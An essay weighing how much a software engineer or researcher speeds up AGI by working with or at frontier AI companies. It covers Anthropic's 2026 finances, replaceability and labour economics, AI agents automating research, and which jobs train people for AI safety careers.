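In 2023, customers supplied only 7% of the money Anthropic needed to pay its bills. A customer mattered then mostly because investors hoped there would be many more like it. By 2026, customers paid for nearly everything, while investors' money accumulated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. With that much in reserve, the company won't cancel a training run over a $2 million loss, but it might plan smaller runs if total customer spending stopped growing.

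### What success tells investors and rivals

If the travel company's assistant works well, the company may tell its shareholders how much it saved. Its competitors then buy similar assistants. Investors see AI companies' sales rising, expect further growth and offer more money, which the companies spend on chips and staff.

Anthropic's share offering raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was to receive about $79.4 billion of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale.

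A rough calculation shows how much of the money Anthropic raised this one customer might account for. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's pace. If the valuation were proportional to revenue, the travel company's $2 million a year would support $44 million of it. But Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself, so the customer would have added about $2.3 million to the cash raised, a little more than one year's payments. Investors don't really reason this way, since they pay for expected growth, but the calculation suggests the signal is worth about as much as the payments, not hundreds of times more.

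Bad news about sales can also affect AI companies' funding. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some financial details at an event. It also reports that people expected Anthropic's public offering to become a benchmark for valuing other AI companies, including OpenAI. Anthropic's customers may therefore affect how cheaply its rivals can raise money.

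Rivals also copy products, though copying can be hard to distinguish from parallel work. Sacra records that Anthropic launched its coding assistant, Claude Code, in February 2025, and that OpenAI released a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May. With only two months between the first two launches, OpenAI had probably started before it saw Claude Code, so the timing isn't clear evidence of copying. Still, each company's sales gave the other a reason to spend more on models that can program.

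A provider can also enter its customers' markets. Spellbook sells software for reviewing contracts and used Anthropic's models. Successful legal start-ups had plausibly helped show that lawyers would pay for such software before Anthropic entered the market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI. Anthropic lost revenue, but the switch may have made little difference to the field because the money went to another frontier company.

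The effect of a signal to investors depends heavily on how surprising it is. ChatGPT was not much more capable than the models OpenAI already offered to developers, but its popularity in late 2022 alarmed Google and helped start a wave of investment. Anthropic already had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, so investors will hardly notice if a travel company joins them. The greater concern for an engineer is being the first to show that AI can profitably do some large category of work.

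### Usage data and feedback

A customer asks an AI assistant to move a flight without changing the hotel, and it cancels both. If a record of the mistake reaches Anthropic, its staff might turn it into a training task, with a program that checks whether the hotel booking is still in place. The next model would then practise on that task and perhaps make fewer such mistakes.

Often the developer never trains on the record. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out training on customers' data unless the customer agreed, although both companies could train on conversations in their consumer apps if users allowed it or hadn't opted out. An engineer can check the contract to see which terms apply. If the travel company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no records.

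Providers can also learn from customers without reading anyone's conversations. They can see which models customers buy and how much they use them, and account managers hear customers' complaints. A travel company that reports detailed failures to a team like OpenAI's cloud engineers helps the provider decide what to train the next model to do.

Training tasks sell for $200 to $2,000 each, which gives a rough idea of what this help is worth. At those prices, a hundred failures that the travel company had documented well enough to use for training would be worth $20,000 to $200,000. That could exceed the $73,000 of computing power attributed to the engineer through payments. Most records are worth far less, because a provider that has seen a million ordinary hotel bookings learns almost nothing from one more.

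### Workers who move to frontier companies

Anthropic may want to hire an engineer who has spent three years making Claude reliable for travellers. If she takes a job there and works on model training, she contributes directly to AI capabilities, and her old employer has unintentionally trained a worker for a frontier company.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express. So it must have added more than 3,000 people, though it's unclear how many came from applied jobs. One employee is 1/5,300 of the staff, a share more than 60 times as large as the travel engineer's 1/340,000 of the revenue. The comparison is crude because the staff includes salespeople and lawyers, and because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code that September. How much someone adds by moving to Anthropic also depends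 on who would have taken the job otherwise.

Even so, an engineer's own later move to a frontier company probably matters more than any of the payments, and she can decide not to make it. She has less influence over whether her colleagues move. If a manager trains 20 engineers, several may leave for frontier companies, but an employer who pays good engineers enough to keep them also makes it harder for those companies to hire them.

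### Small shares of a large total

People who call such effects trivial and people who object that applications pay for the AI race can both be right. The first group is thinking of a single engineer, such as the one responsible for $200,000 of Claude use a year, while the second is usually thinking of all customers together.

Customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue over 12 months, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all on computing, with about half due before 2031. Its reserves and credit at the end of September, plus the money from the share offering, came to about $226 billion, enough to cover only half of what is due before 2031. To recoup its total commitments, Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, according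 to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of Anthropic's revenue brings AGI one year closer. The engineer's share, one part in 340,000, would bring it 93 seconds closer. Her job alone would make almost no difference, but 340,000 jobs like hers would account for the whole year.

The $2 million is too small to affect any particular decision, but that doesn't help her case. Companies order chips in very large batches, so most customers change nothing and a few cause a bigger order. A customer who can't tell which group it belongs to has a small chance of causing a large effect, which on average comes to about its proportional share. The shortage of computing power is a better reason to expect less than 93 seconds, because if one customer leaves, another is waiting to take its place.

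One contributor to the forum thread *Will working here advance AGI?* argued that someone in work as indirect as compiler development could probably do more good than harm by giving even 1% of their income to alignment research or to efforts to persuade governments to regulate AI. The contributor gave no calculation, so the 1% figure is a guess. For an engineer earning $200,000, it would be $2,000 a year. That is much less than $73,000, but it may matter more to a small safety group than $73,000 would to Anthropic.

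Another contributor wanted people to distinguish between refusing a job after weighing the consequences and refusing it just to avoid being involved, which the contributor called "purity ethics". The contributor thought refusal could also make sense as a policy that many people follow, since organisations that good people won't work with are at a disadvantage. For example, researchers and engineers could pledge to work only for AI organisations that met certain standards. This would show companies how many workers cared, and thousands of signatures could change what a company does even if no single refusal would. Customers could try the same thing, but enough would have to take part to outweigh those already waiting for capacity.

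### Why the effects are hard to judge

Yonatan Cale started the thread because he often talked to developers who didn't want to bring dangerous AI closer by accident, but neither he nor they could tell whether particular companies would do so. He asked knowledgeable people for help, invited anonymous answers, and hoped that a few short replies might change someone's career.

The travel engineer's effect is hard to estimate, partly because estimating it requires five guesses: how much revenue depends on her, how much of that revenue Anthropic spends on research, how much that spending improves the next model, how much sooner AGI arrives as a result, and how many other customers would have paid instead. If each guess could be off by a factor of two, the estimate could be off by a factor of 32.

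Companies also keep some of the necessary facts private. Next Silicon, the chip company Cale asked about, was one example. Even Anthropic, which has published hundreds of pages about its business, doesn't explain how it divides computing power between customers and research.

An assessment of a job's effects that was right when someone accepted the job may later become wrong, as Cursor's staff discovered. One contributor to the thread distinguished founding OpenAI in 2015 from taking a job there in 2022. The contributor said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others thought founding OpenAI had badly damaged the chances of cooperation between AGI projects. The contributor thought the effect of taking a job there depended mostly on what the company did between 2022 and 2025. An applicant in 2022 could not have known what the company would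 do in those years, and it released ChatGPT before the end of 2022.

People sometimes disagree about whether a job helps or harms, as with the online archive of research papers and OpenAI's alignment team. One participant thought the team was adding to the danger, and doubted that anyone paid by a company that sells AI capabilities could keep doing good alignment work. Someone who had spent two years on the team replied that its published research was reducing the risk.

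Asking a forum also has problems. One reader warned Cale that forum users can easily call a company harmful, but defending it means getting into an argument. If the defenders stay away, readers may think everyone agrees the company is harmful, and people at the company may decide the forum isn't worth engaging with.

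## How much one person adds

The five-step argument matters to a job seeker only if one person's work makes enough difference. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey doubted that it does. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by 1/6,000. Companies were already putting billions of dollars into capability work, and Expert 8 expected them to put in more whether or not a few worried people joined. The same person might do much more good by influencing how AI organisations behave.

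If 6,000 researchers working for a year bring AGI one year closer, each person's equal share is about an hour and a half. This is small, but it's nearly 60 times the share that the travel company's engineer had through payments to Anthropic.

The result depends heavily on who counts as part of the field. Most NeurIPS authors don't work on the most capable models. If only 1,000 people directly advance the frontier, which fits Mowshowitz's guess, an equal share is almost nine hours. NeurIPS also received more than twice as many submissions in 2025 as in 2021.

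Expert 8 didn't extend the argument to large companies and funders. A foundation that pays for 300 extra researchers enlarges a field of 6,000 by 5%, so it can't claim that its share is negligible.

### Unequal contributions

People do not contribute equally. One forum user commenting on the survey thought the average effect of an extra capability researcher is much higher than the median, because a few people have very large effects. The user suspected the gap is even larger among people who read this kind of career advice. Expert 9 similarly told 80,000 Hours that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of total progress.

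Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 researchers produce half of the progress. Each of them then contributes 1/120 of the total, or three days a year on the same assumption as before, while each of the other 5,940 contributes 1/11,880, or about 45 minutes. The average is still 1/6,000, which is the right estimate for someone with a 1% chance of being in the top group. But someone with an offer from a frontier company has already passed a demanding selection process. If that raises the chance to 10%, their expected share is 1/1,100, or about eight hours.

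Some evidence suggests that contributions are this uneven. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the algorithmic progress they could reconstruct to two changes. One was the Transformer, introduced in a paper by only eight people. Companies also pay as if a few people matter enormously. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. The same money would pay 100 engineers $625,000 a year each over that period. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, from the start-up he had founded.

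Pay is a rough guide to how much a researcher adds, though. Google's payment also covered a licence to the start-up's technology and a payout to its investors. A company that hires a rival's best researcher benefits partly because the rival is weakened, and that part of the benefit adds nothing to overall progress. Meta's record also suggests that highly paid researchers may achieve little in a badly run company.

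Better evidence exists but isn't public. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026, it received data attributing progress to particular staff members. Anthropic removed the detailed description of this data from the public version.

Seniority also affects a person's share. Expert 1 thought that the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. The expert was more worried about some senior jobs, such as raising money for an AI company or publicising its results in a way that creates hype. One successful fundraiser can raise enough money to employ hundreds of researchers, so dividing progress equally among the researchers leaves out someone who may matter more than any of them.

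Even a famous discovery counts only for how much sooner it came than it would have otherwise. If another team would have invented the Transformer two years later, its inventors brought it forward by two years. An ordinary job raises the same question of how much later the work would have been done without that person.

### If someone else would take the job

Suppose a company limits a team to 20 people and offers the last post to a woman who would do 110 units of useful work a year. If she declines, the company hires the runner-up, who would do 100. By accepting, she adds 10 units a year to the company's output, so about 90% of her work would have been done without her.

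The effect on the field depends on what the runner-up does next. If he goes back to fraud detection at a bank, the field gains only her 10 extra units. But if he fills a vacancy at another frontier company, the field gains almost a whole researcher. So the number of people advancing AI can grow even if one company has a fixed number of posts.

Employers can also adjust how many people they hire. Economists describe this with two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *e_s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job falls when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of demand is negative, and its absolute value, *e_d*, is the percentage by which the number of workers employers want rises when pay falls by 1%.

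When one more person becomes willing to work in the field, there is one worker too many at the current rate of pay. Pay falls slightly until the numbers match again. As it falls, employers create some jobs and some existing workers leave for other fields. The new jobs and the departures together have to absorb one worker, and they do so in the proportion *e_d* to *e_s*. Employment therefore rises by

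*e_d* / (*e_s* + *e_d*).

In a field of 10,000 people with a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, pay falls by 1% if 150 more people want to join. Employers then hire 50 more people in total, and 100 who would otherwise have worked in the field go elsewhere, so each newcomer adds one third of a worker on average.

Now suppose that the supply elasticity is 0.2, the demand elasticity is 1, and 120 people want to join. Pay again falls by 1%, but employers create 100 jobs and only 20 people leave, so each newcomer adds five sixths of a worker. By the same arithmetic, a person who refuses to enter the field removes a third of a worker in the earlier case and five sixths in this one.

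If employers keep the same number of posts whatever the pay, *e_d* is zero and a newcomer adds no workers, so the only effect is the difference in quality between candidates. If nobody leaves when pay falls, *e_s* is zero and each newcomer adds one full worker.

Frontier AI research is probably closer to the five-sixths example in the short run. Learning to manage a very large training run takes years, so higher pay can't quickly increase the number of people who can do it. Over a decade, higher pay can attract students from physics or finance, which makes supply more elastic and each worker more replaceable. Someone who refuses a job today may therefore have more effect on the next two years than on the 2030s.

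80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak excuse for harmful work. It says in its career review that companies try to hire the best applicant, so an offer is a reason to think that the person would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra worker increases the amount of work done. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important consideration.

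That last reason is weak, because the two examples differ by a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with the disagreement over how much a year of delay is worth. But the rest of the charity's case seems right. Replaceability would excuse the job completely only if it were close to total, and it almost certainly isn't in a field that is adding staff as fast as Anthropic.

If someone else would have done most of the capability work, someone else might also have done the safety work or argued for better policies, so the excuse also reduces the benefit a person can claim for taking the job. Expert 8 can reply that people who worry about AI are much scarcer than people who can train models. If so, the case for taking the job depends on the person's unusual motives and what they lead the person to do at work.

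### "Better me than the alternative"

Some people argue that a frontier company will fill the post anyway, so it should go to someone who takes the danger seriously. Rogero, who advised engineers against joining frontier companies, thought this argument assumes that the person won't do the capability work any better than the alternative candidate would, will make the company safer, and couldn't help more elsewhere because government policy is hopeless.

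He conceded that the first might be true, but he wouldn't want humanity's future to be something that could depend on his being mediocre at his job. He doubted the second because commercial needs shape safety research at these companies, chances to expose wrongdoing are rare, and earlier employees who tried to steer their companies had mostly failed. He thought the third was plainly wrong, since many policymakers are privately worried, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis can change policy quickly.

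The third assumption is stronger than the argument needs, since an engineer can think policy work is promising and still expect to be bad at it. Rogero's doubt about the second assumption is more damaging to the argument. An engineer's worry makes no difference if they spend the week making training faster, as the other candidate would have done. The engineer has to do something differently, and an applicant should be able to say what that is before accepting the job.

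The argument is stronger for jobs that involve discretion. Whoever runs a company's tests for dangerous abilities decides what to look for and whether to report an awkward result. A careful person in that job could matter a great deal even if the other candidate were equally skilled. It's harder to think of such decisions for an engineer repairing a data pipeline.

### Doing harm oneself

The calculations so far assume that only the outcome matters. 80,000 Hours adds that if a person believes a job is harmful overall, common-sense morality gives them a strong reason not to do it, even if the harm would happen anyway.

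The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will hire someone who would do the research more enthusiastically. A person who judges actions only by their results would tell George to accept, since he would slow the research down and support his family. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation about what other people will do.

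Many people share the intuition. They would say that a guard who beats a prisoner can't defend himself by pointing out that a colleague would otherwise have done it. Others reply that the prisoner is no better off if the guard refuses and the colleague beats him instead, and that George's refusal leads to better chemical weapons. Ethicists have long disagreed about this, and better estimates of elasticities won't settle the question.

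The moral point applies only to someone who has concluded that the work is harmful overall, so Experts 10 and 11 could accept it and still recommend some capability jobs. It is also more persuasive the more directly a person causes the harm. A researcher who designs a stronger model is in or close to George's position. An engineer whose employer buys Claude is more like someone who pays taxes to a government that runs a weapons laboratory, and few people think paying those taxes carries the same responsibility as working in the laboratory.

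### When AI does much of the research

Expert 8 counted people because people did the research in 2021. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.

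If an agent contributed as much in a day as a person, and the agents would be working regardless, a person's share of the labour would fall from one in 6,000 to one in 24,600, less than a quarter of what it was. But if each new researcher directs a group of agents that would otherwise be idle, their work counts toward that researcher's share, and the share doesn't fall. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether people and agents do the same work or different parts of it.

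Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, uses a standard economic model to work this out. Two inputs are substitutes if one can take the place of the other, like butter and margarine. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Anthropic's contributors were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning and interpreting experiments. In the simplest version of his model,

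research output = √(code × other work).

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa thinks the figure is probably nearer 2.5. It could be lower still if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if people now ask for programs they never needed.

In the model, an extra hour of planning or interpretation now adds about 2.8 times as much as before, because there is much more code for it to direct. An extra hour of writing code by hand adds only about a third as much as before (2.8 ÷ 8). The contributions of two frontier researchers with the same job title may therefore move in opposite directions, depending on how each spends the day.

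People at these companies seem to be moving towards the more valuable kind of work. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to enlarge a training run. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote. Someone still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become important bottlenecks.

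Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from April 2026 in which two human researchers spent about a week studying whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

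### How much judgement is left to people

If human judgement is becoming the bottleneck, the few people who supply it matter more. Someone with excellent judgement who is worried about AI would then have reason to be especially careful about capability research. But AI is also taking over some of that judgement, which weakens this argument.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the design of experiments from the coding. A person or a model proposed experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them in either case. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results, which had taken 2.3 times as much computing time. Its runs cost an average of $282, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay.

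Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so their test doesn't cover deciding what is worth studying. They also supplied a quick, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two Claude models lost roughly half or more of their efficiency. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from chance variation.

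Neither the models' final solutions nor the human experts' solutions contained a component that was wholly new to the literature. The models' lack of novelty therefore doesn't prove that human originality still matters, as people sometimes claim it does. Most progress may need very little such originality. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that researchers spend the time between them enlarging systems and fixing what breaks.

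Models still do worse at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, all about safety, so it is limited evidence about capability research, but it suggests that deciding what to work on is harder to automate than deciding how to test it.

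After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, a figure METR considered very uncertain.

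METR's interviewees described AI as an assistant more than an independent researcher. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply to the report in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A researcher who makes those contributions has probably become more influential since 2021, because the rest of the company can now act on a good decision much faster.

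### Limits on computing power

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. Even if they were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast, because its researchers also need chips for their experiments.

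Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. By this formula, Expert 8's figure of 1/6,000 more labour adds about 1/11,000 to the speed of progress. Even that may be an overestimate, because adding one person usually helps less than making everyone slightly faster.

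In the extreme case, a company's chips are always busy, so a new researcher's experiments delay other people's and don't add to the total. Replaceability then applies to chips as well as people, because if a researcher leaves, colleagues use the chips that researcher would have used.

In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model. The computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but work that teams moved to other models made up for about 85% of the drop. A single resignation would presumably leave even fewer chips idle.

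The newcomer can still matter by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn treat this skill as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who is twice as good reaches the same result in half the time on the same chips. Someone who directs 1% of a company's experiments and doubles what they achieve adds about as much as a 1% increase in its computing power for research. Someone who uses the same chips less well than a colleague would have slows the company down. A shortage of chips therefore lowers the average newcomer's contribution but leaves an exceptional newcomer's very large.

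METR saw no sign that a lack of chips, data or new methods would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

AI agents may soon be able to do many of the jobs that a candidate turns down. A company that can't hire an engineer to tune training code might give the work to Claude or Codex at a small fraction of the cost, in which case the engineer's choice to accept or refuse the job has little effect on capabilities. This doesn't yet apply to someone who would set the direction of a research team, but the situation is likely to change soon. AI systems' efficiency at designing experiments, as measured by Jaffe and Sherburn, has doubled about every three months since December 2025.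 If the trend holds and a person accepts an offer now but starts in six months, the AI systems their colleagues use will be four times as efficient at this work by then.

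## What each kind of job teaches

Some people who think capability research does harm still want to do it for a few years, as preparation for safety research. Expert 1, who thought a junior employee's new skills probably outweigh the harm, told 80,000 Hours that frontier companies are a great place for engineers and researchers to pick them up. This argument needs four things to be true:

- Safety research requires skills that the person lacks.
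- A capability job teaches them better or faster than any less harmful job the person could get.
- The person later moves to safety work.
- The training improves that safety work enough to make up for what the job adds to capabilities.

### Engineering skill and research skill

The forum commenter who saw almost no first-order risk in building consumer features with existing techniques said that an engineer in such a job can safely learn Python and the standard machine learning libraries, but won't learn to research problems that nobody has solved or even stated clearly. The commenter concluded that the more a job exercises that research skill, the riskier it becomes.

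Depop's engineer, for example, might learn to find out why a model that worked last month now recommends winter coats in July. Anthropic's pretraining researcher learns to judge which of several network designs to give a week of scarce computing time, and whether a small gain is real or luck, a skill safety researchers need constantly.

The commenter's rule is roughly right inside a frontier company, where most unsolved problems are about making models better. It works less well elsewhere, because many unsolved problems have no bearing on AGI. A hospital researcher who invents a way to detect scans that a model can't read reliably is learning to do research, and so is a doctoral student working on a small network that the next general model will make obsolete. One LessWrong user thought most machine learning doctorates are like that student's. Expert 6 told students to pick whichever project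 would teach them most, but advised against work on the main bottlenecks even when it offered a learning or career benefit.

The commenter also doubted that anyone needs to train in a capability job first, since most alignment organisations don't ask for a set number of years in a similar role. Someone replied that this undervalues maturity in a field. Engineering and research are separate skills, and a person who starts both from nothing may find that each makes the other harder to learn. When a beginner's experiment fails, she can't tell whether the idea or the code was wrong. That seems right, but it's an argument for learning engineering first, which she could do at Depop instead of in a capability job.

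Another suggestion is to do the research and keep quiet about anything dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Soares, one user recommended trying to beat the best result on a benchmark, such as a set of Atari games. He had often had ideas for improving deep learning, but they usually didn't work or had already been tried. He thought that avoiding such ideas would have left him with a worse understanding of AI without delaying AGI at all. A second user preferred reimplementing published results and testing their limits, but agreed that learners should try out their ideas, and said they could keep any real advance private and stop working on it.

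This is good advice for someone studying alone, but it's much less useful to an employee, whose colleagues can see her experiments and whose employer pays her to find the results she would have to hide. A doctoral student who needs publications has a milder version of the same problem.

### Learning research at a frontier company

Rogero accepted the training argument until a coworker pointed out how high the companies' hiring standards are. He now thinks that anyone a frontier company hires for machine learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere. He also considers these companies poor places to learn because of their confusing team structures, high turnover and lack of direct mentoring.

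Some evidence supports the last point. Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training program for safety researchers, discussed managers' workloads in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one on Anthropic's alignment team had 18. A manager who gave each of 18 people an hour a week would spend almost half the working week doing so.

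But someone good enough to be hired may still have a lot to learn. Rogero's objection is also weaker for engineers than for researchers. Anthropic's reinforcement learning team will take someone with four years of software experience, who may never have designed an experiment and would work beside people who do it every day. *AGI safety career advice* says that alignment is short of mentors. It recommends that people with little research experience look for the best mentor they can find, who may well work outside alignment, in a professor's laboratory or at an AI company.

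Some safety work does seem to require experience inside a frontier company. Kidd's program, MATS, pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and found that the companies separate safety research from implementation. An implementation engineer might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. People can't study this outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs with engineers who already know their systems. Working on another team for a few years may be the usual way to get such a job.

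There are now more direct routes into research. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which people do safety research with a mentor and about $15,000 of computing a month. It doesn't require a doctorate or previous machine learning experience, and more than 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety work at the company. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field this year. People who wanted to learn by doing safety research had far fewer places to apply when the 11 experts answered the survey.

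Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Frontier companies are also very selective, so someone rejected by every fellowship can't count on getting a capability job instead.

### Whom safety organisations hire

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research was a main skill in 43% of them, and software engineering in 21%. Slightly more than half of the 758 software engineering jobs didn't also list research. At AI companies, information security, which an engineer can learn at a bank, came up most often, in 49% of the postings, ahead of research at 37%.

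The listings show only the main skills for each job and leave out posts that organisations fill privately, but they match what employers say. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than 10 hiring managers. The managers wanted engineers who had shipped good code somewhere demanding, such as a large technology company or a fast-moving start-up, and who could turn a vague request into a working system. They didn't require experience in AI safety, but applicants had to show that they cared about the risk. BlueDot has some interest in this last finding, because it recommends its own free course as a way to show that concern.

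80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 leaders of organisations in the field. Several said that, except in technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience could be hired after a short course or fellowship. Several also recommended start-ups for engineering experience.

Applied work therefore seems to be adequate preparation for engineering jobs at safety organisations, but not for research jobs. Kidd said that a really excellent programmer can get a job in AI safety, but that people who come to MATS with research experience do much better on average than those without it. All of this is evidence about what employers want, and none of these sources counts how many applied engineers sought such jobs and how many got them.

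There also aren't many jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical safety and 500 in other safety work. This year's fellowships alone will produce about twice that many people, although some people do more than one fellowship and the field has grown since the estimate. Most fellows are junior. Teichman's interviewees were short of senior researchers to supervise junior staff, so they hired people who needed little supervision, preferably those recommended by a colleague they trusted. Someone with three good years at a frontier company but no connection to the hiring manager may have less chance of being hired than a fellow whose mentor knows the manager.

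### How coding agents change the value of experience

Kidd expects coding agents to keep lowering the minimum technical skill that safety research requires, but Teichman's interviewees thought agents were raising the standard for people. Both can be true, since an agent can write an experiment for someone who barely programs, though that person may not notice when the code is wrong. The interviewees said that experienced engineers recognise badly designed code and correct the agent, while junior ones often accept it and leave tangled code that somebody has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

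Software engineers outside AI safety report something similar. *Skills for the future software profession* (Kang, Ray and Roychoudhury, 2026) summarises two discussions among researchers and practitioners, in New York and Singapore. It lists verification and validation (checking that software does what it should) among the key findings. In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026) says he got nearly all of his judgement from thousands of routine fixes and repetitive bits of code, which agents now write. He thinks junior engineers will have to seek out that judgement deliberately.

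Two years of applied work may teach a beginner less than they would have in 2022 if she spends them approving an agent's code. The same is true at a frontier company, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so neither job has an obvious advantage in this respect. It matters more whether her team expects her to understand and defend what the agent produces.

The research skills in demand are changing too. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues found that safety teams at the leading AI companies most wanted experienced "Iterators" with a strong machine learning background. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research program, which is what a capability job teaches best. They were still in demand in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected that within two years, as AI takes over the experiments, people who can invent new lines of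 research would become more valuable. Someone who starts a capability job now to become a good Iterator could finish training just as demand falls.

Demand for managers is likely to last longer. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports a shortage of research managers, who often don't need to be great researchers. Project managers and people managers can do the job well, and people can learn these skills at almost any company.

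A long apprenticeship also leaves less time to use what it teaches. In January, Kidd was planning around AGI in about 2033, with a 20% chance of it by 2028. Someone who starts a two-year training job today will have about four and a half years to use what she learns if AGI arrives in mid-2033, but will still be in training if it arrives by 2028.

### Whether people move on

Expert 4 would not have been surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriended the researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up agreeing that the risk is overblown. That person might never have heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 still leaned towards taking such a job for the skills if the person keeps friends who worry about AI and keeps reading about the risks, but leaned against it otherwise.

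Expert 1 had noticed that people at capability companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Selection must explain some of it, since people who already think alignment is easy are more willing to join and stay. Learning may explain some of it too, because staff see the models up close. It's hard for someone working there to tell which is happening. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about researchers who spend some time at these companies and some elsewhere, and warned that a person can settle into a comfortable job with regular promotions and keep putting off safety work.

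People can also drift without changing their minds about the risk. One safety researcher worried on LessWrong that concerned people sent into capability research would feel pressure to pretend their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then fill up with concerned employees, and outsiders would take this as a sign that somebody was dealing with the problem.

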